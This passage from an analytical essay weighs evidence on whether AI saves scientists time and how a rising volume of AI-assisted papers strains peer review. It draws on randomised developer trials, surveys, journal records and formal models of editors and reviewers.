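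The same tests show how the need for checking can end. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If other tasks go the same way, checking will take much less effort, one task at a time. Until then, a person must still find the 35% that a model scoring 65% misses.

### METR's trials of software developers

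The best-known measurement of AI's overall effect on working time comes from software development. From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose real tasks from their to-do lists, split large projects into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each piece would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI tools, such as the code editor Cursor Pro, for each of the 246 tasks.

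Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers felt about 20% faster, so they misjudged their own speed-up by about 40 percentage points, as Lijo notes. The measured time included writing instructions and waiting for the AI as well as checking and repairing its output, so the 19% figure does not show how much of the delay came from checking.

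Lijo reanalysed METR's data and reproduced the result exactly, but showed that it is more uncertain than it appears. A statistical method designed for small groups gives an interval for the slowdown of −0.2% to 41.6%, which just includes no effect. The slowdown is 24% if it is measured over total hours instead of for the typical task. The data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. After colleagues had reviewed it, work done with AI needed 14.9 minutes of fixing, compared with 9.7 minutes for work done without AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

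The choice of tasks may have biased the result against AI. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalled keeping tasks out of the study if they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, along with large open-ended tasks where AI might have helped more. The participant also thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

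METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. This time AI seemed to speed people up. METR (2026) estimates that developers from the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect. By Lijo's count, only nine developers had returned from the first trial.

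METR considers the second experiment unreliable, mainly because of who was willing to take part. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number of developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI. If those developers gain the most from AI, the experiment understates the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who applied, and its time records were unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once. It concluded that the AI of late 2025 probably did make developers faster, by an unknown amount. Some developers reported very large gains, but the first trial had given METR good reason to doubt such reports.

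METR's latest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), let every participant use AI. They all had eight hours of active working time to make a script that fine-tunes an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This shows that a better model can save people a lot of time, but not how either model compares with no AI. The task was also easier to check than most research, since timing the script shows whether it has become faster.

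The 2025 slowdown was therefore found in a particular group of people using tools that are now long out of date. Its lesson about measurement still applies, because most of the evidence about scientists consists of their own estimates.

### What people report about the time they save

Achim cites *AI in science: Early insights*, a 2026 survey of scientists by Codreanu, Imas and co-authors. Among those who reported that AI saved them time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. This checking makes the saving smaller but doesn't turn it into a loss. For example, a scientist who saves eight hours and spends three of them checking is in the 46% and is still five hours ahead.

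The figure supports the claim that checking limits the gain from AI. It can't show how many scientists lose time, because it leaves out everyone who reported no saving. Achim doesn't give the number of scientists or the wording of the question, so it is unclear how precisely the scientists could separate checking from the rest of their work.

Paul Leonardi, a professor of technology management, and his co-authors surveyed 6,000 people who do digital work in the United States, Britain and Australia, and their results point to a heavier burden. According to the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*, AI saved them about 11 hours a week each, but they spent more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning their instructions. Leonardi's comments suggest that the 11 hours are the saving before that work, which would leave a net saving of a little under five hours.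 More than a third of sessions with AI failed outright, so people had to start again or do substantial rework.

The six hours cover more than checking, so they are not directly comparable with the scientists' figure. Spending that time also doesn't guarantee sound work, since 41% of the workers said they sometimes delivered AI-generated work they could not explain. Glean, the AI company that sponsors the institute behind the survey, has an interest in the subject. It sells a tool for searching a company's internal information, and Leonardi attributes part of the extra work to gathering the files and background knowledge that AI needs.

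Other surveys have found much smaller savings. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), people who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that their working time had fallen by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half reported almost no change, and a few reported working longer. This does not necessarily contradict the 11 hours, since people may fill the time they save with more work, but the gap shows how much the estimates depend on the question asked.

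People can also like a tool that saves them little time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports on 2,898 engineers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with it, yet around 60% said it saved them less than an hour. The correlation between satisfaction and time saved was only 0.34.

Some questionnaires make it difficult or impossible to report lost time. In the literature-review study, one question about time savings offered only positive answers. When another question let users compare the tool with their usual methods, 11.1% found it less efficient. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a case study in climate science, asked 13 scientists how much faster AI had made them. They could answer that it had slowed them down or made no difference, but the smallest speed-up listed was two to three times, so a scientist who worked 30% faster had no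 accurate answer. A better-designed company survey, described in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), let employees enter a negative number of hours saved and also asked how much time they had lost to colleagues' material that they suspected AI had written.

### From software and offices to science

People can estimate how long they spent checking, but even a well-worded self-report will leave out the errors they missed and the hours other people will spend dealing with them. A scientist who skips the checks will therefore honestly report a large time saving.

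Trials that record working time have a related problem unless they also measure quality. Lijo compares time and quality for several published experiments, some of which appear below. All of them used AI models from 2025 or earlier.

| Work | Time with AI | Quality with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | 40% less | Grades 18% higher |
| Consulting, on a task that suited GPT-4 | 25% less | Scores 30% to 34% higher |
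| Consulting, on a task that did not | 30% less | 24.5 percentage points more wrong answers |
| Physicians' clinical cases | About two minutes more per case | Reasoning scores 6.5% higher |
| METR's first software trial | 19% more | No clear difference in later fixes |

The physicians were slower but reasoned better, so their result would look like a failure if only time were measured. By the same measure, the consultants' result on the unsuitable task would look like a success. The results vary so much between kinds of work that none of them gives a number that could be applied to science.

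METR's software trials could overstate or understate how much time AI saves in much of science. A developer can run a program within seconds, and other developers on the project review the change before accepting it. A chemist may wait weeks to learn that an AI-designed molecule does not work, so checking could take longer in science than in METR's trials. On the other hand, METR's first trial tested AI on developers who already knew their work very well. A biologist who can hardly program might save far more time on the same kind of task, but be much less able to tell whether the code is right.

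Even a perfect trial of individual scientists would measure only the author's hours, not those of the reviewer who reads the paper or the colleague who later tries to build on it. To measure the author's time properly, researchers would have to randomly assign real research tasks to be done with or without AI, and have independent experts check the results for errors without knowing which tasks had involved AI. Anthropic has started an experiment that offers quantitative social scientists access to its AI tools. In February and March 2026, before the experiment, it surveyed the participants about their AI use and their output, and it has promised to publish the results later. The participants signed up for a study that offered them these tools, so they may be more curious about AI than their colleagues are.

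## More papers, and too few people to review them

Writing a paper faster with AI saves only the authors' time. An editor still has to decide whether to reject the manuscript at once (a desk rejection) or find reviewers for it, usually two or three. The reviewers are unpaid, and they often read the paper again after the authors revise it. If the journal rejects it, the authors can send it to another, where new reviewers start from the beginning. With two reviewers at each journal, a paper that three journals reject and a fourth accepts takes at least eight reviews.

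Authors don't spend those hours themselves, so they have little reason to count them. In the worked example above, AI cuts the authors' time per paper from 100 hours to 56, and other people spend 24 hours reviewing it. Suppose some authors have an idea for a weak paper, and the chance of publishing it is worth 70 hours of work to them. Without AI they would drop the idea. With AI the paper takes them 14 hours less than it is worth to them, so they write it. But once the reviewers' time is included, the paper takes 80 hours, more than it is worth even to its authors. Economists call a cost that falls on other people an externality. Peer review has always had this externality, and faster writing turns more weak ideas into manuscripts that other people must read.

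### Do scientists write more papers with AI?

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for an effect in 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. The preprints dated from January 2018 to June 2024 and came from the servers arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science). The team left AI research out of its productivity measurements because that field was growing fast for other reasons.

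Few authors say whether they used AI, so the team inferred it from the wording of abstracts. They took abstracts from before ChatGPT, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. They used those frequencies to estimate the fraction of sentences in each later abstract that AI had written or altered, and counted the paper as AI-assisted if the estimate passed 10%. Authors became "adopters" with their first such paper. The team then compared the change in adopters' monthly output with the change among authors who had no AI-assisted papers.

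| Server | Rise in adopters' output | Extra papers a year (separate estimate) | Average papers per author in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 0.83 | 2.38 |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 0.66 | 1.65 |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 0.55 | 1.83 |

The estimates of extra papers come from a different statistical model and equal 35%, 40% and 30% of the 2022 averages. The size of the effect on bioRxiv and SSRN therefore depends a good deal on the method.

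The often-quoted range of 24% to 89% covers different groups of authors. The smallest rise, 23.7%, was on arXiv, among authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. The largest, 89.3%, was on bioRxiv, among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. One would expect this pattern if AI mostly saves people the work of writing in a second language. Some of the extra papers may therefore report sound work that researchers would otherwise have been slower to write up.

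Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the rise. Scientists who were about to write more may have been keener to try AI. The way the team dated adoption adds to the problem, because an author who posts many papers gives the detector more chances to flag one, so a productive spell can look like the result of adopting AI. The team did exclude the month of adoption, when every adopter posts a paper by definition. The team could not tell which co-author had used AI, so it treated all of them as adopters. In fields where papers most often have a single author, the rise was 25.1%.

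The rise in output appeared in all 86 arXiv fields with at least 200 authors in the sample, and under every detection threshold the team tried, although it was smaller under stricter thresholds. The sample includes only authors with at least four papers between 2018 and 2021, so it leaves out newcomers, who might gain more from AI or submit weaker work. It also ends in June 2024, before AI could carry out much of a research project by itself.

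### Complex writing and weaker papers

The same study tested whether readers could still judge a paper's quality by its writing. The team scored the complexity of each abstract by the length of its words and sentences, and checked whether the preprint had been published in a journal or at a conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have been published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The team found the same reversal for promotional language, and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference.

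Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, described something similar in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026). She said AI gives articles a "sheen" that makes them sound better, although the underlying argument "isn't quite there".

The reversal comes from comparing AI-assisted papers with one another, so it does not show that they are worse than other papers on average. It also does not show that complex wording harms a paper's chances, because authors with little to report may let AI rewrite more of the text, which makes it more complex. Publication by mid-2024 is a rough measure of quality, since a preprint from that spring had only a few months to get through peer review. However, the result held when the team adjusted for each paper's month and field.

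### Submissions are rising faster than before

Publishers' reports show much faster growth in 2025 than is usual in science. Achim collects figures from the annual reports of RELX, which owns Elsevier, and of Springer Nature, along with arXiv's counts. Josh Dahl, who runs ScholarOne, a system that many journals use to handle manuscripts, reports in *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026) that first-quarter submissions grew 33% in 2026, after growing 17% in 2025.

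| Where authors submitted | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 3.5 million (2024) | Over 4.2 million (2025) | About 20% |
| Springer Nature | Under 2.4 million (2024) | 3.1 million (2025) | Over 30% |
| arXiv | 248,823 (2024) | 284,486 (2025) | 14.3% |
| ScholarOne journals | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | 33% |

For comparison, Achim cites an estimate that the number of published papers grew by about 4% to 6% a year over much of the twentieth century. The comparison is imperfect because publishers count submissions, so a paper sent to four journals counts four times. arXiv normally receives each paper once, which may be one reason its submissions grew more slowly than the publishers' did, though it also covers a narrower range of subjects.

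Elsevier and Springer Nature together received about 1.4 million more submissions in 2025 than in 2024. If editors sent half of those to two reviewers each, they needed 1.4 million extra reviews.

Computer science conferences have grown faster still. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). The organisers removed those that broke the rules and tripled the programme committee to 28,000 people so that each of the remaining 22,977 had at least two human reviewers. They also ran a trial of AI reviews. Submissions per committee member fell from roughly 1.6 to 1, but tripling a committee in a year probably means taking on many people with less experience.

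### How scarce are reviewers?

Reviewers have become much harder to find. People accepted 43% of invitations to review in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), which summarizes research by Silverchair, the owner of ScholarOne. Editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations to get one review, up from 2.3.

People may be doing as much reviewing as before despite the fall in the acceptance rate, because the number of invitations more than doubled over the same period. For every 100 invitations that editors sent in 2018, people accepted 43. If editors now send 200, people accept 44. People therefore agreed to about as many reviews in total as in 2018, or somewhat more. ScholarOne's pool of reviewers also grew by 54%, so the average member probably agreed to fewer reviews than in 2018.

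Silverchair (2026) describes a system under "accumulating strain rather than in outright collapse". It also warns that talk of a crisis can serve the interests of publishers, funders and the companies that sell to them, including Silverchair itself.

Most of this trend cannot be due to generative AI, because much of it came earlier. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, more than halfway through the period in which the acceptance rate fell from 43% to 22%. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals where the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. *Peer review trends in six fisheries science journals*, by Midway, Hendee and Daugherty, found that the number of invitations editors had to send rose significantly between 2011 and 2021.

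*Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) gives several older causes of the reviewer shortage. The number of papers has grown by about 5% a year since 1952, faster than the number of university academics. More of those academics are on short contracts, which leave less time for unpaid work. Editors send too few invitations to scientists outside the West, where research has grown fastest. Preprints have removed one reward of reviewing, an early look at new results. An emailed invitation is also easier to ignore than a letter from a colleague.

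The sudden growth in submissions since 2024 fits the timing of AI better, but that timing is the main evidence in the publishers' totals that AI caused it. Stronger evidence would require examining the manuscripts.

### One journal opens its records

The editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, did that for everything they had received since January 2021. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews, including rejected papers, which outsiders never see. They ran the abstracts through Pangram, a commercial AI detector that scores each text from 0% to 100%. Checks on 230 full manuscripts showed that a high score for the abstract usually meant heavy AI use throughout.

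Submissions rose by 42% between two periods of almost two years each, one starting in January 2022 and the other in January 2024. Gartenberg and colleagues describe the first period as before ChatGPT, but its printed end date is November 2023, so it includes ChatGPT's first year. They attribute nearly all of the growth to AI because papers with little or no AI writing became fewer while the others multiplied. That does not quite follow, because a paper that would have been written anyway, but is now drafted with AI, moves from one group to the other without adding to the total.

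The next table shows what happened to papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. An invitation to revise is the best result a new submission can normally get.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

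Papers that scored above 30% did much worse, although the gap is smaller than it looks in the last column. Almost a third of the reviewed papers in the bottom row had received neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise, compared with 6% in the top row, presumably because AI-heavy papers tend to be recent. Among reviewed papers with one of those two outcomes, editors invited revisions for 15% of those that scored above 30% and 23% of the rest. Reviewers therefore read about 6.5 AI-heavy papers for each invitation to revise, compared with about 4.3 other papers.

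AI writing may be a sign of a weak paper rather than the cause. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, those with more AI writing were not significantly more likely to fail. Authors who rely heavily on AI may be those whose papers would have done poorly anyway, in which case AI just lets them submit more.

The journal coped by recruiting. It increased its deputy editors, who do the initial screening, from six to eleven, and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. The average load on each deputy editor and reviewer stayed about the same, and the load on each senior editor sometimes fell. But some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year, many of which they reject without review. The extra work fell on more volunteers, who could have spent the time on something else.

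Reviewers have started to use AI too, and more than 30% of recent reviews contained some AI writing. In comparisons that adjusted for differences between manuscripts and between reviewers, the AI-written reviews focused more on theory and less on data. They had no detectable effect on whether editors rejected a paper, perhaps because editors ignored them and relied on their own judgement or on the other reviewers. A reviewer who saves time by using AI may therefore pass work on to the editor, much as an author who uses AI passes work on to the reviewer.

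This study and the preprint study both used a standard readability formula and found that AI makes abstracts harder to read, but they interpreted low readability in opposite ways. Kusumegi and colleagues treated hard-to-read prose as a traditional sign of careful research. Gartenberg and colleagues treated it as bad writing, and found that less readable papers were slightly more likely to fail the initial screening.

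### How overload could feed on itself

Bergstrom and Gross argue that a shortage of reviewers can bring in still more submissions. Their mathematical model has one prestigious journal with a fixed number of slots. Reviewers give each paper a score equal to its true quality plus a random error, and the journal accepts papers whose scores clear a bar. Authors have a rough idea of how good their own paper is. Submitting costs them c, which includes the delay if they fail, and acceptance is worth v. They submit if:

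chance of acceptance × v > c

If acceptance is worth five times the effort of submitting, authors submit whenever their chance of acceptance is above 20%. That chance depends on how accurate the reviewers are. The table shows it for a paper one unit of quality below the bar and a paper one unit above, where a unit is the standard deviation of quality across all papers. To keep the arithmetic simple, the bar stays fixed and authors know how good their papers are.

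| Typical size of reviewers' errors | Chance for the weaker paper | Chance for the stronger paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 2% | 98% |
| 1 unit | 16% | 84% |
| 2 units | 31% | 69% |

When reviewers are accurate, the weaker paper isn't worth submitting. When their errors reach two units, its chance of acceptance passes 20% and it becomes worth submitting. An increase in submissions can start this process, because editors must then ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to less able ones, and either makes reviews less accurate. Weak papers are then more likely to be accepted, so authors submit more of them, and reviewers have still more to read. Where several journals compete, authors send good papers that were rejected by chance to the next journal, where they need reviewing again.

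The load in Bergstrom and Gross's model levels off, even though they write of a "meltdown". It settles at a higher level than it would if accuracy were constant, and takes longer to return to normal after a temporary surge. Only a lasting change can raise the load permanently, and the changes they emphasise predate ChatGPT: bigger career rewards for publishing in top journals, a growing number of journals, and competition between those journals for the same reviewers.

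In the model, AI would lower c. If c halved, authors would need only a 10% chance of acceptance instead of 20%, and the weaker paper in the table would become worth submitting even with errors of one unit. In practice c would fall by less than writing time does, since AI doesn't shorten the wait for a decision. The model also holds the number of papers and their quality fixed, so it leaves out the most obvious effect of AI, which is that people write more papers.

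Desk rejection could relieve the pressure. In the model, a single journal that rejects the least promising papers without review makes authors, reviewers and readers better off, as long as its editors judge reasonably well. But journals share reviewers, so a journal that sends out a doubtful paper gets all the benefit of the review, while the added fatigue among reviewers affects every journal. Bergstrom and Gross therefore expect journals to desk-reject too little. Journals don't pay reviewers, so they can't attract more by raising wages, but they could start paying them, charge authors, or limit submissions.

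In the model, less accurate review always makes authors and reviewers worse off, but it can either raise or lower the average quality of published papers, the outcome that matters most for scientific progress. In one example, adding journals increases the reviewing load but also improves what readers get, because rejected papers receive more chances and journals become more selective. The whole loop could therefore operate at full strength without making the published literature any worse.

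### Growing pains or lasting damage?

Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, is more pessimistic in *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), a 16 July editorial subtitled "Slower, worse, and more expensive". Thorp writes that human checking of AI-generated papers is "creating bottlenecks" and takes more human effort, not less. Submissions to *Science* and other journals are growing because AI speeds up research and writing. Software can flag invented references or altered images, but a person must interpret each report and raise it with the authors. Thorp doubts that better models will solve the problem, citing an argument that errors will persist as long as scientists use language models, which link words by probability instead of reasoning.

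Zhao Bin, of Fudan University in Shanghai, replied a week later in Huxiu's *批驳Science主编最近对AI认识的10个角度* (2026), titled as a rebuttal from ten angles. Zhao accepts that false citations and heavier reviewing loads are real, but thinks it is a mistake to treat early problems as permanent. People once distrusted Wikipedia and preprint servers too, and both improved. Human authors also make errors, and AI models now have ways to check their own reasoning that earlier ones lacked. Zhao blames the "publish or perish" system, which rewards people for how many papers they publish, and points out that top journals were slow and expensive long before AI. Zhao also complains that the editorial gives no figures and does not weigh the extra checking against the time AI saves elsewhere in research.

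On incentives, the evidence from *Organization Science* supports Zhao. Gartenberg and colleagues compared two groups of 48 business schools. The first group had published much more in certain journals after a ranking began to count them in 2005, and the second was similar but had responded less. After ChatGPT's release, submissions from the first group grew more, and papers with signs of AI writing made up practically all of the difference. AI made it easier to respond to an existing reward. If universities keep that reward, the problem could last however good AI becomes, so Zhao's diagnosis justifies less optimism than Zhao draws from it.

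Zhao writes that three years ago anybody could spot an AI-written paper, and now it takes an expert. Zhao counts this as a sign of progress, but it would also worry a reviewer, because it makes weak papers harder to dismiss at a glance. Still, Thorp's argument from how language models work doesn't rule out better AI easing the load, because human authors make mistakes too.

Zhao's complaint about missing figures is fair, and the published evidence supplies only some of them. The records of *Organization Science* support the claim that the journal became "more expensive", at least in volunteers' time, but they do not show that it became slower. The few articles with substantial AI writing that it has published give no sign that it became worse.

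### Strain, or slower progress?

A rough calculation suggests that *Organization Science* still receives more promising papers than it used to. With 42% more submissions, the number of promising papers would fall only if their share dropped by 30% or more. After ChatGPT's release, editors invited revisions for 10.3% of all submissions, and for 12.2% of those that scored below 30% for AI. If these low-scoring papers resemble what the journal used to receive, the share fell by about 16%. The calculation is weak evidence, because a journal with limited space invites only as many revisions as it has room for. It does indicate that a large increase in poor papers can make editors' jobs much harder without reducing the number of good ones.

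Delay comes closer to measuring speed. The median time from submission to acceptance grew by 23 days between 2018 and 2025, according to the website Journal Metrics, whose other figures match Silverchair's. But if every paper comes out 23 days late, journals still publish as many each month. The delay slows research when one team waits for another's published result before starting work, and preprints let many teams avoid that wait. Much of the period from 2018 to 2025 also came before ChatGPT was released.

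The delay is small compared with what it would have been in a system with fixed capacity. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time a job takes is proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is the share of time that staff are busy. If reviewers were busy 80% of the time and submissions grew by 20%, u would rise to 96% and papers would take five times as long. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article on the use of AI in peer review, says that journals with fixed capacity face a choice between longer delays and lower standards as they fill up. *Organization Science* and AAAI added people instead, and journals can also desk-reject more papers.

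None of these figures show whether standards have slipped, which matters most for progress. If reviewers caught a smaller share of deliberately planted errors as submissions grew, that would be evidence for the link that Bergstrom and Gross assume in their loop but do not measure.

The ScholarOne figures also show little sign that reviewing took more time away from researchers' own work up to 2024. Editors spent more time looking for reviewers, but the number of reviews that people agreed to do hardly changed. The figures stop just before submissions began to grow by 17% and then 33% a year, and it is too early to tell whether reviewers will do more or journals will check less.

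## Why cheap papers make it harder to find the good ones

Journals could cope with far more submissions if editors could quickly see which ones deserved a reviewer's time. Editors have always judged this partly by the work a paper required. A paper with five experiments and two large data sets took months of skilled work, and a researcher without a promising idea seldom thought it worth doing. Editors could therefore infer something about the author from a paper's ambition, which economists would call its scope, before anyone had checked the results.

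Writing quality gave similar information. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, calls the written paper "proof of work" because readers took a fluent, well-organised manuscript as evidence of good research. AI has broken the link between good writing and good research, which fits Kusumegi and colleagues' finding that complex writing no longer goes with success among AI-assisted papers. The same has happened in hiring. Galdin and Silbert, cited by Achim, found that generative AI made tailored job applications less informative, so employers became worse at identifying the stronger applicants.

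Losing these signals could harm science even if the number of papers never rose. Of the formal arguments, Achim's *The Verification Bottleneck* comes closest to predicting a net slowdown, and it relies on this effect alone.

### A model of authors, editors and reviewers

In Achim's model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor doesn't. Each researcher submits one paper and chooses its scope, x, which the editor can see. The editor announces in advance the depth, r, to which reviewers will examine papers of each scope. Reviewers are volunteers who decide how much time to give. The state of production technology, τ, represents AI. As τ rises, a paper of any given scope takes less effort to produce, until it takes almost none.

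In the version of the model with explicit formulas, a reviewer looks for decisive evidence that the paper's idea is sound. The knowledge that the review can be expected to establish is:

verified value = π(x, θ) × (1 − e^(−λr))

Here θ is the researcher's quality, π is the chance that the idea is sound, and λ determines how quickly the evidence turns up. If λ is 1, a review of depth 1 confirms 63% of sound ideas, depth 2 confirms 86%, and depth 3 confirms 95%. No review confirms an unsound idea. The editor has to set aside x × r units of reviewing time, so a paper with twice the scope needs twice the time for a review of the same depth.

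Extra scrutiny confirms more good ideas when it goes to better researchers, because more of their ideas are sound. Suppose a strong researcher's ideas are sound 60% of the time and a weak researcher's 20%, and each submits a paper of the same scope. An editor who could tell the two researchers apart could have the strong one's paper reviewed to a depth of 2 and the weak one's to a depth of 1, which would confirm 0.645 sound ideas on average. An editor who couldn't would have both reviewed to a depth of 1.5, which takes the same time but confirms 0.622, about 4% fewer.

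### How cheaper writing wastes reviewers' time

Researchers in the model want deep reviews because their reward is the knowledge that the review establishes, minus the effort of producing the paper. In the example, a review of depth 2 instead of depth 1 is worth 0.14 of a confirmed idea to the strong researcher and about 0.047 to the weak one. The editor can use this difference by reserving deep reviews for broad papers. The weak researcher then writes a narrow paper, as long as the extra work of writing a broad one outweighs what the deeper review is worth to them.

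When papers take less effort to produce, that deterrent disappears and the weak researcher starts to imitate the strong one. The editor can respond by requiring even more scope before granting a deep review, but this gives reviewers more to read. The table continues the example, assuming that a narrow paper has a scope of 1, that the effort of producing a paper rises with the square of its scope, and that before AI a scope of 2 was just enough to deter the weak researcher. It leaves out any extra scientific value in the broader papers.

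| Cost of producing a given paper, compared with before AI | Scope needed to deter imitation | Reviewing time to set aside for each broad paper |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 17.3 | 34.7 |

Achim proves a general version of this. If the editor keeps a fixed difference in reward between the two kinds of paper, and the broad papers must still yield some verified knowledge, the reviewing time required eventually exceeds any finite budget.

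An editor would give up on that policy long before then, but the alternatives also waste time. The editor can give broad papers less scrutiny, which makes them less tempting to imitate, or give narrow papers more, which makes weak researchers more willing to keep writing them. So even the best possible rule gives strong work less scrutiny than it merits and weak work more. Moving an hour of reviewing from weak papers to strong ones would establish more knowledge, but it would also bring back the incentive to imitate. As a last resort, the editor can treat all researchers alike, which Achim calls pooling.

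Reviewers respond by withdrawing. They decide how much time to give by weighing the knowledge that an average hour of reviewing establishes against the other things they could do with that hour. When more of their effort goes to weak papers, the average falls, so they offer fewer hours, and verified knowledge falls again. If the cost of reviewing rises with the square of the hours, then for small changes:

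total loss = loss with reviewing time unchanged × 2/(2 − ε)

Here ε is the percentage by which verified knowledge would rise if reviewing time rose by 1%. At ε = 0.5, the multiplier is 1.33. For example, if poorly directed scrutiny alone would reduce verified knowledge by 3%, the total reduction is 4%, because reviewers cut their time by 2%, which lowers verified knowledge by another 1%.

### The theorem and its limits

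Achim's main result, Theorem 5, concerns T, the total time that reviewers supply, and V, the knowledge that peer review verifies. Under the model's assumptions, there is a finite level of production technology beyond which any further advance, from τ₁ to τ₂, has these effects:

T(τ₂) ≤ T(τ₁) and V(τ₂) ≤ V(τ₁)

If the model has more than one equilibrium, T and V refer to the one in which reviewers supply the most time. According to the theorem, if the editor could observe researchers' quality, every advance in technology would raise T and V or leave them unchanged.

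The inequalities are weak, so past the threshold V can fall or stay the same. It levels off if the editor eventually treats all researchers alike, because there is then no distinction left to lose. Achim computes an example of this in which reviewers can stop as soon as they find decisive evidence. The editor at first demands broader and broader papers from strong researchers, then narrows the difference between what it demands from them and from others, and finally demands the same from everyone.

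Achim also gives conditions under which T and V keep falling as long as papers keep getting easier to produce. Roughly, better researchers must have an advantage in work that is broad and lightly reviewed, so that it is always worthwhile to treat them differently. The explicit formulas meet these conditions if reviewers still have enough routine checks to do after they find the decisive evidence. Even then, Achim shows that reviewing time, V, always stays above a fixed positive minimum, so its decline must flatten out.

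The theorem compares two levels of technology past the threshold, not research with and without AI, so it does not show that AI slows research overall. Before the threshold, making papers easier to produce can increase verified knowledge, for instance by making it worthwhile to write up ideas that used to take too much work. Verified knowledge could therefore rise and then fall, but still end up higher than it began. Achim does not estimate where the threshold lies, so the model does not show whether the AI of 2026 has passed it.

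The theorem also doesn't give the size of the fall. It could be small. In the example with two researchers, an editor who can no longer tell them apart loses only 4% of verified knowledge before any reviewers withdraw. But the loss grows when there are many weak papers and they are very weak. Suppose one paper in ten comes from the strong researcher, the other nine come from people whose ideas are sound 2% of the time, and reviewers have time for an average depth of 1. An editor who can't tell the strong papers from the weak ones then verifies 27% less knowledge than one who can.

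### How realistic are the assumptions?

Two assumptions do most of the work: that AI doesn't make reviewing any easier, and that editors can't observe quality.

Achim assumes that AI changes neither the burden of an hour of reviewing on a scientist nor the time a review of a given depth takes. Reviewers are already trying to reduce that time with AI. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. Whether this helps depends on what the AI checks. Achim proves that tools which reduce the time needed for a review of a given depth never reduce verified knowledge and can increase it. They also encourage reviewers to spend more time reviewing, because each hour achieves more. Automatic checks of calculations, code and formal proofs would qualify, but an AI-written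 report that lets a reviewer skip the paper would not, because it makes the review shallower as well as faster.

Kostakos would redesign papers around such tools. Authors would submit a 1,500-word brief and a software-verifiable appendix of any length. AI models would check the experimental record, and human reviewers would judge only whether the work was worth pursuing. In Achim's terms, this would shrink the amount people have to review, however broad the project.

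Achim proves that better checking tools help when production technology is held fixed. But AI is improving both at once, and the theorem doesn't show which effect is larger. The assumption about reviewers' time could also be too optimistic. If AI lets scientists do more research in an hour, they give up more research for each hour they spend reviewing. Achim treats authors and reviewers as separate groups, and notes that merging them would make the bottleneck worse, because easier production would draw people away from reviewing.

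The assumption of hidden quality matters even more, because without it the result reverses. If editors could see how good each researcher's work was, they would not need to use scope as a signal, and making papers easier to produce could only help. Real editors have some of this information. They know some authors' records, they read the methods before choosing reviewers, and at *Organization Science* they still reject a larger share of papers with heavy AI writing at the first look. Achim shows that any reliable information of this sort, available before review, raises verified knowledge or leaves it unchanged, and that past the threshold it becomes more valuable as papers get easier to produce. But relying on authors' records puts newcomers with excellent papers at a disadvantage, because they have no record.

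Other assumptions have attracted less attention, but would also change the prediction:

- **Better research.** In the model, AI makes papers cheaper to produce but doesn't make the ideas in them more likely to be sound. AI that helped researchers choose better ideas would raise verified knowledge directly, as in Agrawal and colleagues' example of the drug search.
- **Authors who want scrutiny.** Authors in the model benefit only from what reviewers confirm. Real authors benefit from acceptance even if the result is wrong, so a weak author may prefer a hasty review to a deep one.
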